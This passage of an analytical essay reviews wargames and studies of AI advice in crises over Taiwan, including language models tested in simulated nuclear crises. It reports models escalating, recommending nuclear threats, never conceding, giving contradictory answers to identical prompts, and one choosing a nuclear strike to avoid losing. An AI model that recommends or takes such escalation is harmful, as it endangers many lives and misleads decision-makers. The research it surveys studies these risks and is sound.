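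In autumn 2025, Joshua Keating, a correspondent for Vox, played a version in Washington with the roles reversed. As he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), he and a group of political staffers and China specialists acted as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. Their AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later, it malfunctioned and killed Americans. Keating reports that all the groups kept a person in the loop and stuck to that decision as the crisis got worse.

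The organisers had written the accident into the script, so the game does not show whether the players' caution would have prevented it. Keeping a person in the loop also does not determine how much that person contributes. One option in the American version let the AI choose the target while a human decided whether to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado worked under the same arrangement and had about a minute to decide.

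The deputies in the Hoover game, by contrast, were planning for the next seven days, and they decided how much authority a ship's crew would have when it had only a few seconds to act. If they insisted on human approval, the crew might have to give it without time to check what it was approving.

### An adviser at the cabinet table

The Carnegie workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan examined leaders' own decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh gave experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts questioned it before they would rely on it, which led to the argument that AI may slow leaders down.

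They also discussed how such an adviser might affect the group's debate. It could point out problems with the group's favourite plan or suggest an option everyone had overlooked. But people might hesitate to contradict it. One expert compared having AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Under time pressure, officials might agree with the AI because disagreeing would take longer to justify.

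AI could also change how much influence each agency has. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems, which would favour the Defense Department. If the Pentagon brought ten military options, each with a simulated outcome, and the State Department brought a two-page memo proposing talks, the president might find the military options more convincing simply because more work seemed to have gone into them. Officials could then spend most of their time on the wrong choices, even if they had plenty of it.

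The Carnegie experts had particular trouble interpreting intelligence that suggested China had removed people from part of its decision-making. Beijing might do this deliberately to show commitment, much as RAND's players did. But a Chinese ship's setting could influence Americans only if they had some way of knowing what it was.

Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials will treat a malfunction as intentional. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operated the weapon. If Chinese leaders reacted the same way, the accident in the Hoover scenario would be more dangerous than the same mistake by a sailor. The Hoover game had no version in which a human made the mistake.

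### A rival with unknown software

In early 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS ran a randomised game to test whether uncertainty about an opponent's AI makes people more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security took the role of Green, a nuclear power. Green's treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival called Purple. The countries were fictional, but the arrangement resembles the one between the United States, the Philippines and China.

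One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on only one kind of pressure. But with about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

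In the discussions, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do put more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out. The other group strongly favoured sending more surveillance to the region, although they recognised that Purple's warning software might mistake it for preparation for an attack. They expected direct communication to reduce that danger, but Chinese officials have a record of not answering calls, which makes this less reassuring in a crisis over Taiwan.

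This is the problem with visible precautions that the RSIS commentary described, and here experienced people chose the precaution while aware of the problem.

In later rounds, Purple attacked Orange's bases and then Green's satellites and early-warning radars. Players had to choose which parts of Purple's command network to disrupt in response. CSIS concludes that not knowing an opponent's algorithms makes escalation more likely only after fighting has begun, when an attack meant to slow the opponent could also blind its nuclear forces.

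The experiment does not support CSIS's broader conclusion that AI poses no risks on its own, because the players had no AI tools and the organisers did not give one group less time than the other. The result is evidence against the idea that merely knowing about a rival's AI makes officials reckless.

### Working software in the room

In most of these games, players knew the AI only from a paragraph in a briefing. Players can easily distrust a system they have never used.

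Some organisers have begun using working AI in their games, though mainly as a player or an opponent. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023 in which a human team and an AI team each acted as the National Security Council in a Taiwan Strait crisis. In November 2025, the institute had NATO defence attachés play against an AI adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis to test whether an off-the-shelf system could imitate a state convincingly. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) states that the game did not evaluate the attachés' decisions.

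The US Army drew a different lesson from a cyber defence game set during a war in the Pacific. Afterwards it began considering more autonomy for AI agents, especially in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Executives from 14 technology firms took part, and they may have been more comfortable with automation than the officials in Schneider's games. The task also differs, because staff can reconnect a computer that an AI agent wrongly disconnects but can't undo a missile strike on a fishing boat.

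No published game yet seems to have had rival human teams each consult a working AI adviser during a crisis over Taiwan. The Air Force trials used working tools, but their crews solved planning problems and did not have to decide whether to fight.

### Did faster tools make players hurry?

People mostly did not use faster software to make faster decisions. Players in the Hoover games withheld authority from the machine, while the Carnegie experts and CSIS players asked for more information. In RAND's game, events sped up because machines acted on authority people had already given them. This suggests that leaders would not automatically turn faster software into faster decisions, which weakens the second claim in the argument about escalation. At Minab, however, an administration that had already decided on war used the software to prepare a larger attack.

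American players also like to buy time. Schneider says they nearly always begin by hedging, with intelligence work, covert operations and perhaps a minor cyber operation. She calls this "the throat-clearing move". Hedging keeps their options open, but an opponent who discovers the cyber operation may not see it as a pause.

Neither the Hoover nor the CSIS game varied the time available, so neither tested how the same people would act with five minutes left or whether a shorter decision window leads to escalation. The players also faced less pressure than real leaders would. Keating's group deliberated over coffee and bagels, no player could lose a ship or a city, and nobody had to explain a failure to the public. Fear might make real leaders more cautious than the players, or more willing to shoot first.

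An earlier Hoover wargame series, with 580 players in about 115 teams, examined cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command systems. Schneider found that cyber operations did not create uncertainty and fear but could give players misplaced confidence, which led to escalation. Commanders who trust AI too much might run a similar risk even when they are not short of time, and looking only for signs of panic could miss it.

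Many games about Taiwan simulate combat, with players moving ships and counting losses. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against using these games to answer political questions about deterrence or controlling escalation, because those questions require different information from questions about combat. A combat game might show that faster targeting sinks more Chinese ships without showing whether Beijing would then stop fighting or use nuclear weapons.

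Outsiders also have trouble checking many official games. In the 1960s, stenographers took down what players said, but Schneider says recent Pentagon reports are usually polished summaries written for the organisation that paid for the game, and tend to leave out embarrassing remarks. A reader may learn that a team chose to strike, but not that it misunderstood the software's advice.

Nationality may also affect the results. Schneider ran the same game with NATO players and with military officers in South America, and the South Americans were more likely to attack the opponent's nuclear forces early. She thinks this may be because NATO officers have heard about nuclear stability for fifty years. In Keating's game, Americans played the Chinese leaders, so their caution is evidence of how Washington insiders think Chinese leaders would behave. A real Chinese commander deciding whether to trust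 the AI would also have to consider a political commissar, a party committee and the recent purges of superiors.

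## What language models do in simulated crises

In most of those wargames, the AI was only described to players, so they never had to deal with a real system's advice. Researchers have studied that advice separately by putting large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, into simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American agencies already use such models to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action. Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign, and the Pentagon wants Agent Network to give commanders options within seconds.

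Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. An officer in Hawaii could do the same if a dozen ships left Fujian. If the model tends to rank a show of force above waiting for more information, a commander with ten minutes may read only the first option and have no time to debate the ranking, as a staff with a day could. It therefore matters which options models favor, how consistent their answers are and whether a deadline changes those answers.

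### The first tests

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. As Elbaum and Panter describe the study, one model at a time played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to prefer answers that people rate highly. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human experts did, but GPT-4o matched them on only 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

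In an exercise by George Mason University's National Security Institute, GPT-4 was more cautious than a human team. Institute staff played China against each of them in separate games. The humans threatened force, used cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly proposed high-level talks and defensive steps. The China players backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 they attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese island groups near the Chinese coast, perhaps because its caution encouraged them. Each team played only once, though, and the China players were Americans who were not fully separate from the human team.

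### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

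In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne placed on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). All-out conventional war is 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a threat to destroy major cities is 850. The numbers rank the actions but do not measure damage. The models read descriptions of the actions but never saw the numbers.

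Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. Either side could also win earlier by gaining enough territory.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
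| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 changed far more than the other models. Its median peak, the highest level it reached in a typical game, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. At 175 a country moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 lies between a threat against cities and a final warning. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold of 450 in one of six games (17%) without a deadline and in all eight games with one, counting its game against itself twice.

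Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini's average action hardly changed. The deadline therefore made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive on average as the other two models already were.

One of GPT-5.2's deadline games was a race for mineral deposits, in which the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 was behind. It reasoned that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It chose a limited strike and won.

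The models' restraint had limits even without a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached level 850 and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125, the level at which a country says it is considering nuclear weapons. American and Chinese headquarters would probably use different models, and testing each model alone would not show how the two would interact.

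### What the deadlines tested

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In games without a deadline, the models faced a test of their alliances or a struggle between a rising and a declining power, while in the others they faced the mineral race, a standoff, a plot to overthrow their government or an expected nuclear attack. The prompts for some deadline games also encouraged nuclear action. In the expected-attack scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

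The mineral race prompt did not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one of its two games and 725, a series of tactical strikes, in the other. The prompts' nuclear language therefore cannot explain the whole change, though two games are not many. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the expected-attack scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds would be a better comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

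Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from a rule that simulated accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and tactical strikes in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of the expected-attack scenario. Replacing the two accidental results with what GPT-5.2 chose would lower its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, which is still well within the nuclear range of the scale.

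The scale also makes it hard to tell threats from strikes. In four of GPT-5.2's eight deadline games, the highest action it chose was a tactical strike. In the other four, it was a threat against cities or a final warning, which rank above tactical strikes even though they don't involve firing a weapon. Payne treats all eight games as cases of nuclear use, but the highest action alone does not establish that for the latter four.

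The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model could even win by destroying the enemy's cities if the enemy did not do the same in that turn, whereas a real nuclear power would retaliate. The territory rule may help explain why no model made concessions, since a model that conceded would usually have lost territory.

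The most important point for the argument about decision time is that the deadline, which was counted in turns, did not give the models less time to think. They went through the same three phases of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. The deadline did make waiting riskier, because a side that was behind when it arrived would lose for good. The games therefore test whether a model will strike when it is about to lose its chance, but not whether haste makes its judgement worse.

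*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) better isolated the effect of a closing window of opportunity, though with older models. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o-mini to answer on a scale from 0 to 100 whether it would order a military intervention within a month. He varied seven facts in the briefing, including public support, the chance of victory and whether the window would close soon or stay open for a year. He ran all 128 combinations 100 times each in five scenarios. Two of the scenarios resembled a war over Taiwan. In one, the model led a country that claimed a self-governing island, and in the other it led a country that might defend the island.

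A closing window raised the average score by about 1 point, compared with 26 for high public support and 23 for a high chance of victory. It had no detectable effect for the country claiming the island and added about 3 points for the defender. Chupilkin then tested four more models in a scenario resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The closing window raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points and changed the other three models' scores by less than 2.

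In both studies, one model reacted strongly when an opportunity was about to close, and the rest reacted little. That model was a Claude model in one study and a GPT model in the other, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how sensitive it is to deadlines.

### The same question five times

A military adviser recommends actions without carrying them out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) put eight models closer to that role by asking them what a country should do. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

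The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences to some versions. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The options appeared in random order.

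The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

The models often gave contradictory answers to the same prompt. The next table shows how often a model gave the same answer to an escalation prompt in all five runs, and how often it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

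| Model | Same answer five times | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asks DeepSeek once cannot tell that another run might have produced a very different recommendation. The software could quickly repeat the question five times, which would reveal the variation, but someone would then have to work out why the answers differ, and a ship's crew does not have time for that. Consistent answers are not necessarily safe either. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

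Recommendations also depended on the country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, found models most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. That study covered foreign policy in general and used older models, so both results can be right.

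Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some prompts, saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's games, with very different results. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark results are counted per answer and Payne's per game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length of games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used them in a far larger share of the games than that. Much of the remaining difference is probably because GPT-5.2 faced an aggressive opponent over many turns in the games, under rules that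 rewarded escalation.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high. The models also could not ask for more information or consult allies, which are often the most sensible responses to an ambiguous warning. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, they tended to use it to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

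### A few added words

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. One change lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

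Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. A more general instruction to balance its aims against the risks cut it by 28%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8%. The de-escalation instruction also reduced nuclear actions from about six in the ten runs to none. The model still escalated over the 14 days in every version, but the two most effective changes left the final day's score about 40% lower.

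Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that simple measures can help, but they tested only one model, in a scenario that began without an invasion or cyberattack. They expected that model to be a hard test because it was poorly trained, and larger models may respond to the measures as well or better. Finding out would require testing them, preferably in a simulated crisis with a deadline.

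A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable without making them more correct. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably have reduced the contradictions they found. But if a model is almost equally likely to recommend either of two options, at a low temperature it may recommend the same one every time, and the officer will not learn that the choice was close.

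A lower escalation score is not always better. The simulation did not measure whether countries achieved their other aims, and at George Mason, GPT-4's caution may have encouraged the attack on Kinmen and Matsu. Prompts can also increase escalation. Tadross and Jonker want Thunderforge to help commanders act more often than their enemy, and an instruction based on that aim might make a model more aggressive.

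### From ruler to adviser

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models in his simulation led countries, whereas an officer can ignore a model that only gives advice. An adviser can also suggest more options. In the George Mason exercise, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public information campaign that the human team had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, which would be a serious fault if nobody had time to ask again.

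In Payne's games, the models had to forecast their opponent's next move, as real advisers do. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. Some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted only another threat. The accident rule then turned GPT-5.2's final warning into an all-out attack.

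Software that forecasts Beijing's behaviour from past exercises could fail in a similar way. After years of correctly predicting that the ships would go home, it might make the same prediction on the day they did not, and its good record would make that wrong forecast more convincing.

The effect of bad advice depends on how often people follow it. The West Point cadets followed it about 8% of the time when identifying aircraft, but officers in a hurry might more often follow bad advice about whether to use force.

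Military versions of these models may also behave differently. Developers can train them further on military documents or connect them to classified files, and might remove some of the safety training that makes commercial models refuse requests. GPT-4-Base's behaviour in Rivera's study suggests that removing safety training could increase escalation, though one model is weak evidence. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat was close, but he cannot confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

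The language a model works in may also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, but they cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. PLA staff would presumably work in Chinese. Jensen and colleagues advise testing each system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have when deployed. The rates for commercial models cannot replace that test, because even small changes to a prompt can alter a model's advice.

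### A test with people and a clock

To find out whether a model's advice becomes more dangerous when time is short, researchers would have to let people make the decision and vary how long they have. Officers or officials could all receive the same briefing about ships leaving Fujian, with half given an hour to decide and half given five minutes. The events in the scenario, including any deadline for a response, would be the same for everyone, so only the time to think would change, unlike in Payne's games.

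Within each half, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of two versions of the model's advice. One would rank a show of force first and the other would rank gathering more information first. The second could come from the same model with Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation instruction, so the experiment would also test whether a less aggressive model leads to less aggressive human decisions. The researchers would need to generate both texts beforehand, because a model answering live might give each participant different advice.

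Researchers should test whether the ranking influences people more when they have five minutes than when they have an hour. Suppose 40% of the people who have five minutes and see force ranked first choose force, compared with 20% in each of the other three groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 140 people in each group, or 560 in all, more than twice as many as the 214 players in the Hoover game.

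Researchers should also record how long participants spend on the advice and whether they open the original reports, because choosing force after checking the satellite images is a different kind of decision from accepting the first line of the advice. A fifth group without any AI advice would show how often people choose force unaided. PLA officers would be unlikely to take part, so even a clear result would cover only one side of a crisis over Taiwan.
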